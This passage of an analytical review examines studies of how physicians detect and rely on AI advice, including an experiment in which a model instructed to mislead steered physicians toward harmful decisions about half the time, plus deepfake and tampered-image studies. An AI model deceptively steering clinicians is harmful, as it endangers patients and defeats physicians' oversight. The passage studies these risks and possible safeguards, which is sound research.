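The order of the conditions could also have changed the estimate. Trust can carry over as well as wariness, so physicians who used the aligned AI first may have been more willing to believe the adversarial one. The abstract describes the experiment as randomised but doesn't specify whether the order was. Physicians would build up the same trust in a hospital assistant that had worked well for a year before someone tampered with it, so the effect would not be merely an artefact of the experiment.

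### Whether expertise and authority are enough

Barrit and colleagues conclude that physicians cannot make conversational AI safe to use in medicine "through expertise and decision-making authority alone". According to Medical Economics, both the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians say AI should support physicians rather than act autonomously. For physicians to be the safeguard in that arrangement, they must be able to recognise bad advice and be free to reject it.

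The argument's first premise is that these physicians had both advantages, which seems right, since they were working in their own field and no one overruled their decisions. They lacked the other people who normally catch mistakes, such as a pharmacist who queries a dose or a colleague on the ward round, but leaving those people out was appropriate because the conclusion is about what physicians can do alone.

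The 49% rate of harmful decisions strongly supports the claim that the advantages did not prevent harm. Physicians followed the AI 83% of the time when it steered them towards the correct option and 49% of the time when it steered them towards the harmful one. If they could not tell good options from bad, they would have followed it equally often in both conditions, provided it was equally persuasive. The 34-point difference suggests that their expertise gave patients some protection, though far too little.

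The physicians' authority also prevented some harm. About half the decisions were harmful, but all of them would have been if the adversarial AI had acted alone and followed its instruction every time. The results therefore don't support removing physicians from the process.

The abstract also reports "no clear protection associated with clinical experience". This finding is limited because every physician in the experiment was an expert, so the comparison was only between more and less experienced experts. If the first ten years of practice give most of the protection and the next ten add little, a comparison among physicians who all have at least ten years will find almost no effect. Testing whether expertise itself protects would require a group without it, such as physicians from unrelated fields. Columbia DBMI describes experienced primary care physicians as more resilient than less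 experienced users to ordinary AI mistakes, but those may be easier to resist than an assistant that can respond to objections.

The argument also depends on physicians not recognising that the AI was steering them. Physicians gain little from the authority to overrule an assistant if they see no reason to use it. The low number who suspected steering is good evidence that they didn't recognise it, subject to the doubts about how the researchers asked. It also limits how far a hospital can rely on its staff to report an adversarial AI. If 2 in 225 physicians suspect such an AI, there is about a 64% chance that none of the 50 physicians using one at a hospital will suspect it.

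The last step is from the experiment to real clinical use, and most objections concern this step.

### Written cases and trust in the researchers

In *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, Yesil (2026) accepts the main finding but names the use of simulated cases as a limitation. The cases were anonymised and may have come from real patients, but the physicians could not examine anyone. In an intensive care unit, they could check an assistant's description of a patient by looking at the monitor, testing the patient's pupils or asking a nurse what had changed overnight.

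In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, critical care nurses described checking AI recommendations against monitor data and their own assessment of the patient. One said, "I never apply something that I have not seen directly myself". Such interviews record what people believe they do, which may not match their behaviour. In the simulated intensive care unit of Festor and colleagues, physicians did not go back to the patient or the chart more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

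Checking also helps only when examining the patient can show that the advice is wrong. A physician can see whether a patient is awake, but no examination will tell her whether a drug will raise his chance of surviving. The objection is therefore stronger for errors about the patient's present condition than for errors about what treatment will do. The physicians in the experiment made both diagnostic and treatment decisions, and separate results for each would show how widely the objection applies.

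A physician with twelve patients and a ringing telephone has less time to question advice than a volunteer working through written cases, but the volunteer may check less because she knows that no patient will die if she gets a case wrong. Nobody can say in advance which effect is larger. A realistic simulation with a mannequin and a full set of records would be the acceptable test closest to real work.

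Physicians may also have trusted the assistant because researchers gave it to them. People who join a study reasonably expect that an ethics committee has approved it and that nobody is trying to trick them into dangerous decisions. If that expectation made them less careful, the experiment overstates how easily an AI could mislead them outside a study.

A hospital's assistant comes with assurances similar to those of a study tool. The hospital chose it, its lawyers read the contract and colleagues use it every day. A physician might well trust it more than an unfamiliar study tool, and someone who has taken part in psychology experiments may expect a trick in a study. The objection that physicians followed the assistant because they trusted the researchers would be stronger if the comparison were with an AI that a physician found online. Researchers could test it by telling some physicians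 that the assistant is an experimental prototype and others that it is already in routine use. If both groups made harmful decisions at about the same rate, trust in the researchers could not explain much of the result.

### What a worst-case test can establish

The model misled physicians because researchers told it to, and a normal medical AI assistant has no such instruction. Yesil therefore warns that the experiment does not show that everyday tools are malicious.

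The experiment was designed to show what could happen, not how often it does. It was a worst-case test, in which researchers deliberately create a dangerous condition and observe the result, as engineers do when they crash-test a car. This is an established method in AI safety. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the risk of releasing the model for anyone to modify. Even after this training, it performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company already rated below its "High" level of capability for biological and cybersecurity risks. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

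A reassuring result of this kind can settle a decision, because if the worst case is tolerable, its probability hardly matters. An alarming result needs a second number. Suppose a fraction p of the decisions that physicians make with AI involve an adversarial assistant, and all the others involve an aligned one. If the experiment's figures applied, the overall rate of harmful decisions would be

2% + p × 47 points

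If p is one in a thousand, 2.047% of decisions would be harmful. In 100,000 decisions, the adversarial AI would add 47 harmful ones to the 2,000 that would occur anyway. A hospital with a limited budget would then do better to work on preventing the 2,000. The experiment measures how much harm an adversarial AI adds when it is present, but provides no information about p.

However, an average over all decisions can hide how suddenly such harm would arrive. Thousands of physicians may use the same model, and one changed instruction could affect all of them at once. In a hospital where physicians make 200 comparable decisions a day with the assistant, p would jump from 0 to 1 overnight, and harmful decisions would rise from about 4 a day to 98 until someone noticed. A hospital could reasonably prepare for this even if it seemed unlikely, as it does for a power cut.

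Someone might create such an assistant, for instance an intruder who wants to hurt patients or a supplier who wants to sell a treatment. The supplier's aim would differ from the one in the experiment, since the most profitable option is not usually the most harmful. It could be a drug that works slightly less well than a cheaper one. Physicians might find that harder to notice than a dangerous choice, though it would harm each patient less, so the 49% cannot be assumed to apply to this case.

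Although this was a worst-case test, 49% is not an upper limit, because another model might have misled more physicians. The result also cannot be deduced from how a model behaves without a hidden aim. Measuring how often models try to mislead people without being told to requires a different study. Akbulut and colleagues found that frequent attempts do not reliably mean frequent success, so researchers need to measure both to estimate the risk.

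If physicians alone cannot protect patients, other safeguards are needed. Yesil wants designers to strictly limit what a model can output before its advice reaches the clinician, but the experiment did not test this or any other safeguard. Its design suggests that checking the model's instructions would be a simpler one. The two conditions used the same model with different instructions, so a hospital that controlled those instructions and checked them regularly could have found the problem without any physician becoming suspicious. This check would fail if the harmful aim came from the model's training rather than its instructions. The hospital would then have to test the model on cases with known answers and look for recommendations that experts consider harmful.

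## Detection: whether clinicians notice

A doctor who gets misleading advice may notice that an answer is wrong, suspect that the assistant is steering her, or reject the advice. Each of these can happen without the others. In the table, the assistant recommends sending the man with chest pain home for a week.

| What the doctor does | How it can happen on its own |
|---|---|
| Notices an error | She sees that the assistant has misreported the ECG. She takes this for a slip, finds the rest of the argument convincing and books the appointment. |
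| Suspects steering | The assistant has now advised sending four patients home in a row, and she wonders whether someone set it up to keep the emergency department empty. She finds no mistake in today's advice and follows it. |
| Rejects the advice | She sends everyone with new chest tightness to the emergency department and barely reads what the assistant wrote. |

Some doctors in experiments have followed bad advice despite having doubts, as the two junior physicians did when they gave in to the nurse in the simulated intensive care unit.

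Most research measures only whether people follow the advice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (whether the answer affects the decision). All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined skepticism. Blanchard and colleagues add that people can check an answer and still miss the error. A doctor might look up the aspirin dose the assistant recommended, find it correct and then trust the assistant's false statement about the ECG more.

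Doctors have good reason to suspect steering less often than they notice errors. Honest assistants also make mistakes, so one bad answer is weak evidence of manipulation. Suppose a doctor would notice bad advice in 5% of cases with an honest assistant and 50% with an adversarial one, and she initially believes that one assistant in 1,000 is adversarial. Each bad answer she notices multiplies the odds that hers is adversarial by 50/5 = 10. After one, the odds are about 1 in 100, so she would reasonably assume it was an ordinary mistake. The odds become about even only after she notices bad answers in three cases in a row. Many doctors in a trial may therefore notice individual errors even if almost none suspect steering.

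### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a doctor can tell bad advice from sound advice and how readily she objects to advice in general. The "signal" is what she is trying to detect, in this case bad advice.

| | She objects | She does not object |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | Hit | Miss |
| Sound advice | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The term "correct rejection" is confusing here, because it means the clinician rightly found nothing wrong with the advice and accepted it. The hit rate is the share of bad advice she objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound advice she objects to.

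Signal detection theory assumes that each piece of advice seems wrong to a clinician to some degree, and that she objects when this impression passes a threshold. It treats her impressions of sound advice as varying along a bell curve, and her impressions of bad advice as a second curve of the same width, shifted towards "wrong". She makes mistakes because the curves overlap. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. Her response bias, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

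Nobody can observe these curves, but researchers can estimate d′ and c from the two rates with the function z. It converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(84%) = 1 and z(16%) = −1. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here they are for two invented doctors:

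| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary doctor | 84% | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 | −½ (1 + 0) = −0.5 |
| Trusting doctor | 50% | 16% | 0 − (−1) = 1 | −½ (0 − 1) = +0.5 |

The wary doctor is no better at telling bad advice from good, but she catches much more of the bad advice because she objects more often to all advice. This tendency to object gives her a negative c.

If d′ is 0, a doctor cannot tell bad advice from sound advice. A doctor shown one sound and one bad recommendation side by side would correctly pick the bad one in Φ(d′/√2) of pairs, where Φ is the inverse of z. That is 50% of pairs for a d′ of 0, 76% for 1 and 92% for 2. The physicians in the simulated intensive care unit stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5.

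Whether a doctor should be wary or trusting depends on how often the advice is bad and how much each kind of mistake costs. The best threshold is:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(sound answers / bad answers) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

If 5% of answers are bad, there are 19 sound answers for each bad one, so the best c is 0 when a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. When they do equal harm, the best c for a doctor with a d′ of 1 is 2.9, at which the doctor objects to fewer than 1% of bad answers. Doctors with a reliable assistant may therefore be right to lean towards trusting it, but this leaves them vulnerable if someone tampers with it.

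### Physicians judging false abstracts

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a small study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians would have acted on the true abstracts in 31 of 40 ratings (77.5%) and on the false ones in 23 of 40 (57.5%).

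If a true abstract is the signal and acting on it is a hit, then:

d′ = z(77.5%) − z(57.5%) = 0.755 − 0.189 ≈ 0.57

c = −½ (0.755 + 0.189) ≈ −0.47

A d′ of 0.57 means that physicians discriminated only weakly between true and false abstracts. Given one of each, they would pick the true one about two times in three. The negative c (−0.47) shows that they leaned towards acting. Treating the false abstract as the signal instead leaves d′ unchanged and makes c +0.47, because physicians who tend to act on abstracts object to them less often.

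The estimate is very uncertain. Even if all 80 ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for d′ would run from about 0 to 1.15, so the physicians may have been unable to tell true from false, or their d′ may have been twice the estimate.

Having only 20 physicians rate four abstracts each creates two more problems. First, pooling their ratings can make them look less discerning than they are. Suppose two physicians both have a d′ of 1. One acts on 93% of true abstracts and 69% of false ones, and the other, a much more cautious one, acts on 31% and 7%. Their averages, 62% and 38%, give a d′ of only about 0.6. Second, if all the physicians read the same four abstracts, the result for false claims depends on just two texts, and one unusually convincing text could account for up to 20 of the 23 decisions to act on a false claim.

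The physicians also rated the abstracts' quality. On average they gave the true ones 3.15 for accuracy and the false ones 2.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The abstracts they would act on scored higher for accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar. Yesil takes this to mean that physicians decided whether to act on an abstract by how persuasive it felt. But physicians who had already decided to act may have given higher ratings to justify the decision.

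The study also measured rejection, which is not the same as noticing an error. A physician might decline to act on an abstract, true or false, because her hospital does not offer the treatment.

### Why suspicion needs a comparison

A study of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans shows why researchers need to compare how often clinicians suspect a misleading AI with how often they suspect an honest one. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists looked at a mixture of real and synthetic scans of patients with pituitary tumours. They labelled 19.3% of the synthetic images as synthetic, but also 16.7% of the real ones. Their d′ was about 0.1, barely better than guessing.

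If 25% of physicians in a trial of misleading advice report something odd about the adversarial AI and 5% do so about the aligned AI, d′ is about 1.

### Radiologists before and after a warning

Researchers have tested forewarning most directly with fabricated or altered medical images, which radiologists first read without knowing that anything is wrong.

In an early example, *CT-GAN* (2019), three radiologists read computed tomography (CT) scans of the lungs, some of which researchers had altered by adding or removing signs of cancer. The radiologists first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 were altered. On average, 99.2% of the added cancers and 95.8% of the removals deceived them. Only one radiologist mentioned anything abnormal, some noise near one of the removals.

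The researchers then told the radiologists about the alterations and asked them to find the altered places in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added cancers but only to 90% for removed ones. Even with the warning, the three radiologists could not reliably recognise removals. Together they identified 2 of 30, and they wrongly reported a removal at 5 of 23 places where there had never been a cancer. They reported removals at a higher rate in untouched places than in altered ones, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

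A radiologist can examine a tumour that has been added to a scan, but if one has been removed, she sees only tissue that looks normal. Omissions in an AI assistant's advice may be similarly hard to notice. A doctor who is wrongly told that the ECG has not changed can check the tracing, but if the assistant never mentions the ECG, she has no false statement to catch.

A newer study, led by Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, tested 17 radiologists from six countries. They first diagnosed 154 X-rays and rated the quality of the images, not knowing that ChatGPT had generated half of them (abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News, *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*). The researchers then asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual (Radiological Society of North America, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, 2026).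 Seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated. With so few radiologists, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 64%.

After learning the purpose of the study, the radiologists classified images as real or synthetic with 75% accuracy. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On a second set of chest X-rays, half of them generated by a model built at Stanford to produce such images, their accuracy averaged 70%.

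The detection rates of 41% before the warning and 75% after it can't be compared directly, because the 41% is a share of radiologists and the 75% is a share of judgements, and guessing would get half of the judgements right. The 41% is also compatible with very poor detection of individual images. The unwarned radiologists had seen 77 synthetic images, and noticing one might have been enough to reveal the study's purpose. A radiologist with a 1% chance of recognising each synthetic image would have a 54% chance of recognising at least one.

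The 75% figure also does not show how often radiologists mistook real X-rays for fakes. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five AI-generated images escaped detection. If this applies to the ChatGPT images, the warned radiologists detected 80% of the fakes, and their overall accuracy of 75% implies that they also called about 30% of the real X-rays fake. A hospital that issued such a warning would have to handle many doubts about genuine images.

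*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four radiologists who knew from the start that they were looking for AI images. They judged 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones, one at a time. Their hit rate was much lower than in the study by Tordjman's group, but their sensitivity (how well they could tell synthetic images from real ones) was almost the same.

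| Warned radiologists | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tordjman's study, ChatGPT images | About 80% | About 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.3 | +0.8 |

The main difference was that Wang and colleagues' radiologists needed stronger evidence before they called an image synthetic. This made them miss many synthetic images, because 80% of the set was synthetic, a proportion nobody had told them. The two groups' skill may have differed despite their similar d′, since different models had generated the images and one set may have been harder.

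The high proportion of synthetic images also made the radiologists' suspicions look unusually reliable. When they called an image synthetic, they were right 96% of the time. If only one image in 1,000 were synthetic, and they flagged synthetic and real images at the same rates as before, fewer than 1% of their suspicions would be correct.

These studies are only indirect evidence about AI advice, because an artificial image is not necessarily misleading. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports that the radiologists in Tordjman's study made the right diagnosis from about 92% of the images, whether real or fake, so they didn't need to recognize a fake to read it correctly. A doctor using an AI assistant already knows that a machine wrote the advice and must judge whether it is wrong. The altered CT scans are a closer test of this, since following them would have led to the wrong treatment.

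### How researchers ask

Researchers can ask doctors about their suspicions in several ways, and the answers are not interchangeable. For a doctor who has used an adversarial assistant, the question might take one of these forms:

| Type of question | Example | What affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open report | "Do you have any comments on the assistant?" | She may leave out a doubt that seems too vague to mention |
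| Prompted question | "Did any of the advice seem wrong?" | The question may make her look for faults, which raises both hits and false alarms |
| Forced choice | "We told one of your two assistants to mislead you. Which one?" | She has to choose, so her general readiness to object no longer matters |

Open reports probably miss a lot. Blanchard and colleagues cite research suggesting that people seldom stop to judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. A doctor working through cases is trying to treat patients, and she may not consider whether the assistant is honest until she is asked about wrong advice.

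Wang and colleagues show that a forced choice can change the result substantially. When the radiologists saw images one at a time, they recognised only 34% of the more realistic type of synthetic X-ray. The researchers then showed each radiologist the images of this type that that radiologist had missed, each beside a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists picked out the synthetic image in 1,379 of 1,690 pairs, or 82%.

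Much of this improvement comes from asking radiologists to choose between two images instead of judging one. A hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 7.6% give a d′ of about 1.0, and a radiologist with that sensitivity should get 76% of pairs right without being any better at recognising fakes. The low hit rate for single images partly reflected the radiologists' reluctance to call anything synthetic. But the synthetic images in the pairs were all ones they had already missed, which should have been harder than average, so seeing a real X-ray alongside probably helped too. The benefit varied widely between radiologists. With images from one of the two models, one radiologist got 98% of pairs right and another 61%.

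Wang and colleagues note that radiologists at work usually have no matching real image for comparison. Similarly, a doctor with one assistant never sees the advice an honest version would have given. A high score on a forced-choice test therefore does not predict that she would report a problem at work.

A forced choice would still be useful in a crossover trial such as the one by Barrit and colleagues, because every physician used both versions of the AI. If none of the 225 physicians had any sense of the difference, about half would choose correctly, and more than 127 would rarely do so by chance. If 150 chose correctly, d′ would be √2 × z(150/225), or about 0.6. That would show some awareness of the difference, even if hardly anyone had reported it without being asked.

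Researchers would have to ask this question last, after the open and prompted ones, because it gives away the deception. But a correct choice would not prove that the physician had doubts when she made her decisions. Learning that one assistant was dishonest might lead her to reinterpret an odd remark she had thought nothing of at the time.

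## Reliance: how far advice moves a decision

Doctors sometimes follow advice they doubt and reject advice in which they see nothing wrong, so whether they notice a problem doesn't show how much the advice affected them. Reliance is a change that advice causes in a decision. Suppose an assistant recommends the emergency department for the man with chest pain, and the doctor sends him there. She relied on the advice if she would otherwise have sent him home, but only agreed with it if she had already decided on the emergency department.

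Reliance is a behaviour and can differ from trust, which is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option, or who trusts the adviser in general but rejects one recommendation. In the paper's experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with an AI's help, and half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. These explanations hardly changed average trust (4.40 on a seven-point scale, against 4.45 without them), but when people had first answered wrongly and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 39% of the time with explanations and 30% without.

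Questionnaires give only a rough idea of how much people rely on an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

When a decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can measure reliance by degree:

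weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In the earlier example, the physician rejects a vasopressor dose of 0.50 but still raises her own from 0.10 to 0.18, so the weight is 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting study, the weight on a human expert's advice was 0.55 when the researchers pooled all the rounds and 0.44 when they averaged over participants. Pooling gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. There is usually no halfway point between two diagnoses, so studies of diagnosis need a different measure.

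### Asking for an answer before the advice

In an answer-then-revise design, a participant answers alone, sees the advice and then keeps or changes the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI at the right times, and 20 used this design. Only two of the 22 had participants with relevant expertise, so most of the evidence on these measures of reliance comes from lay people.

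Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

They summarise the first two rows as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and the last two as relative self-reliance (RSR):

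RAIR = cases of correct AI reliance / all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

RSR = cases of correct self-reliance / all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

A doctor who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment would have a RAIR and an RSR of 100%. A doctor who always followed the AI would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who always ignored it would have the reverse.

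*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, shows why the first answer matters. The dermatologists followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, probably because they had often reached the same answer themselves. Advice that contradicted their first answer was no more likely to change it when the advice was correct. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a RAIR of 10.0%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 85.6%, so they gave up a right answer 14.4% of the time.

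Advice can influence a doctor without changing her answer, but RAIR and RSR don't measure this because they leave out cases where she and the assistant agree. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If the doctor plans to send the man with chest pain home and the assistant recommends the same, that agreement may stop her from looking at the ECG again.

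Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may also change how the doctor treats it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, and changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their answer about 95% of the time.

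The radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% in the group that answered first, whose revisions alone suggested that the AI had almost no influence. Those who saw it from the start agreed with the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. For findings that needed urgent care, the gap was only 2 percentage points. This evidence is weak because the study had so few radiologists and Fogliato and colleagues used a lenient threshold for statistical significance. If the effect is real, an answer-then-revise trial will underestimate reliance in a hospital where the advice appears together with the case, giving an RAIR that is too low and an RSR that is too high.

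The trial by Everett and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered before seeing it. But the AI tended to repeat the diagnoses of physicians who had answered first, so their lower scores may partly reflect worse advice.

### CORA's right and wrong answers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* measures RAIR and RSR in 46 physicians who work with skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 questions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each text it cited supported that answer, and kept or changed the original answer. The invitation did not disclose that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

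Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts allow a full breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **608** |

RAIR = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

RSR = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a net gain of 87 decisions or 11.8 percentage points. Of the 23, 17 were over-reliance. In the other six, CORA had just confirmed the physician's correct answer, so the change did not come from following CORA.

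A measure based only on final answers would make over-reliance look much worse than it was. Physicians gave a wrong final answer in 61 of the 92 decisions (66%) where CORA was wrong, but in 44 of those 61 the physician had already been wrong before seeing the advice.

The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so physicians might have corrected some of the 110 mistakes just by taking a second look. The last row of the breakdown suggests that this was rare, since physicians corrected none of their 44 mistakes on a second look when CORA was wrong too. But these questions may have been harder, and a wrong answer from CORA may have reinforced the physician's own.

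Average accuracy rose so much because CORA was right in 171 of the 219 decisions where only one of the two, physician or CORA, was right. If a worse system had been right in 48 of those decisions and wrong in 171, and physicians had relied on it to the same degree, they would have corrected about 31 wrong answers and abandoned about 61 right ones. Accuracy would then have fallen by 4 points. A rising average can therefore hide a degree of reliance that would be dangerous with a worse AI. It can also hide harm to individual patients. If the cases had been real, the 17 patients behind the harmful reversals would have been better off with a physician who had never seen CORA.

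Physicians also missed 61 chances to adopt a correct answer. If they had accepted every CORA recommendation, they would have been right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The physicians did not meet that standard, even though the AI helped them.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

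Reliance differed sharply depending on whether the physician thought at least one cited text supported CORA's answer.

| | No citation seemed to support it | At least one seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice (RAIR) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When citations seemed to support the advice, physicians accepted correct advice much more often but resisted wrong advice much less often. In 15 of 23 cases, they gave up a right answer for a wrong one that came with such citations. A cited text can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

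Physicians had some reason to consider whether a citation seemed to support CORA's answer. Among the decisions in the table, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when one did and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. But a lack of apparent support was a poor reason to reject an answer, since CORA was still right twice as often as the physician. By being cautious in those cases, physicians kept 23 right answers and 33 wrong ones.

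The split does not prove that citations caused the difference, because supportive and unsupportive citations were not randomly assigned. Physicians rated the texts after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have read the texts more generously. The questions may also have differed. If a wrong answer closely resembles the right one, a textbook passage is more likely to seem to support it, and the physician is more likely to doubt herself. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%.

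Researchers could test causation by randomly attaching to the same answer a citation that supports it, one that merely concerns the same subject or one that contradicts it. Experiments with other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment raised RAIR without significantly lowering RSR. An explanation can therefore help people accept good advice without making them equally vulnerable to bad advice, but researchers have to measure both effects.

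### Imperfect advice about sepsis

Sivaraman and colleagues tested physicians with an AI that was often wrong about the cases they were given. The AI finds 100 similar past patients, compares how many died after each treatment and ranks the treatments by risk of death. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the treatments the original clinicians chose, but that advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The experiment ran from October to December 2025 and used six complex cases.

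The 228 American critical care physicians each treated four to six of these patients, choosing among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. One randomly chosen case came without advice. For the others, each physician saw one of three formats: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. A decision counted as optimal if the expert panel had rated no other treatment higher.

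| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. Physicians without advice also beat that figure, so the comparison shows only that physicians did not follow the AI blindly. Physicians scored 9 points higher with the recommendation than without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). Sivaraman and colleagues' preregistered analysis, which used the experts' full seven-point ratings, gives even weaker evidence of a benefit. The single recommendation did lead to significantly better decisions than advice on which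 options to avoid.

Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the result to what they call advice adaptation, in which a physician moves towards a recommendation without accepting all of it. They placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid volume along one side and vasopressor use along the other. If the AI recommends no fluid and no vasopressor, and the physician gives no fluid but starts one vasopressor, her plan is adjacent to the recommendation because it matches on fluid and is one step away on vasopressors.

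Physicians chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, up from 8.0% without advice, and rejected it in the other 73.2%. But the AI also influenced some of the decisions counted as rejections. For a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure, the share of physicians who chose to start a vasopressor only if fluid did not work rose by 24 percentage points when they saw the single recommendation. The AI could not have recommended this, because its list of treatments contained no conditional plans.

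Counting adjacent plans can still miss the effect if researchers combine all the cases. Across all cases, physicians chose adjacent plans 33.3% of the time without advice and 33.2% with a single recommendation. But the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones.

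A single recommendation moved physicians towards the exact treatment it named by a similar amount whether the advice was good or poor. When physicians were given several options and the advice was poor, the share choosing one of the named treatments rose from 1.8% unaided to 17.8%.

The evidence for adaptation has two weaknesses. Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result. They also did not ask physicians for a first answer, so they could compare how often different physicians chose each plan but could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind. A physician who chose an adjacent plan may already have intended to choose it.

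Some physicians reported reconsidering their decisions. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". If feeling watched was enough to make physicians more careful, a sham recommendation might have had some of the same benefit, but the experiment had no sham arm.

### Why the damage differed

Planted errors lowered diagnostic scores by 14 points in the Pakistani trial, and clinicians made harmful choices in about half of decisions after advice from adversarial AI. Poor recommendations did no such visible damage in the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues. The choice of comparison group explains part of this. The other two trials compared bad advice with good advice, so the differences they measured include the loss of good advice's benefit as well as any harm from bad advice. Sivaraman and colleagues compared advice with no advice. Their 56.3% also averages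 over cases with good and poor recommendations, which can hide harm from the poor ones.

The range of options may have protected the sepsis patients, but this is conjecture. A physician who half-believes a treatment recommendation can give a little less fluid, whereas one who half-believes a diagnosis still has to choose. Partly following bad advice helps only if the best treatment lies in that direction, as it often did in these cases. If the AI had recommended a large amount of fluid for a patient who needed a diuretic, even a compromise could have been harmful.

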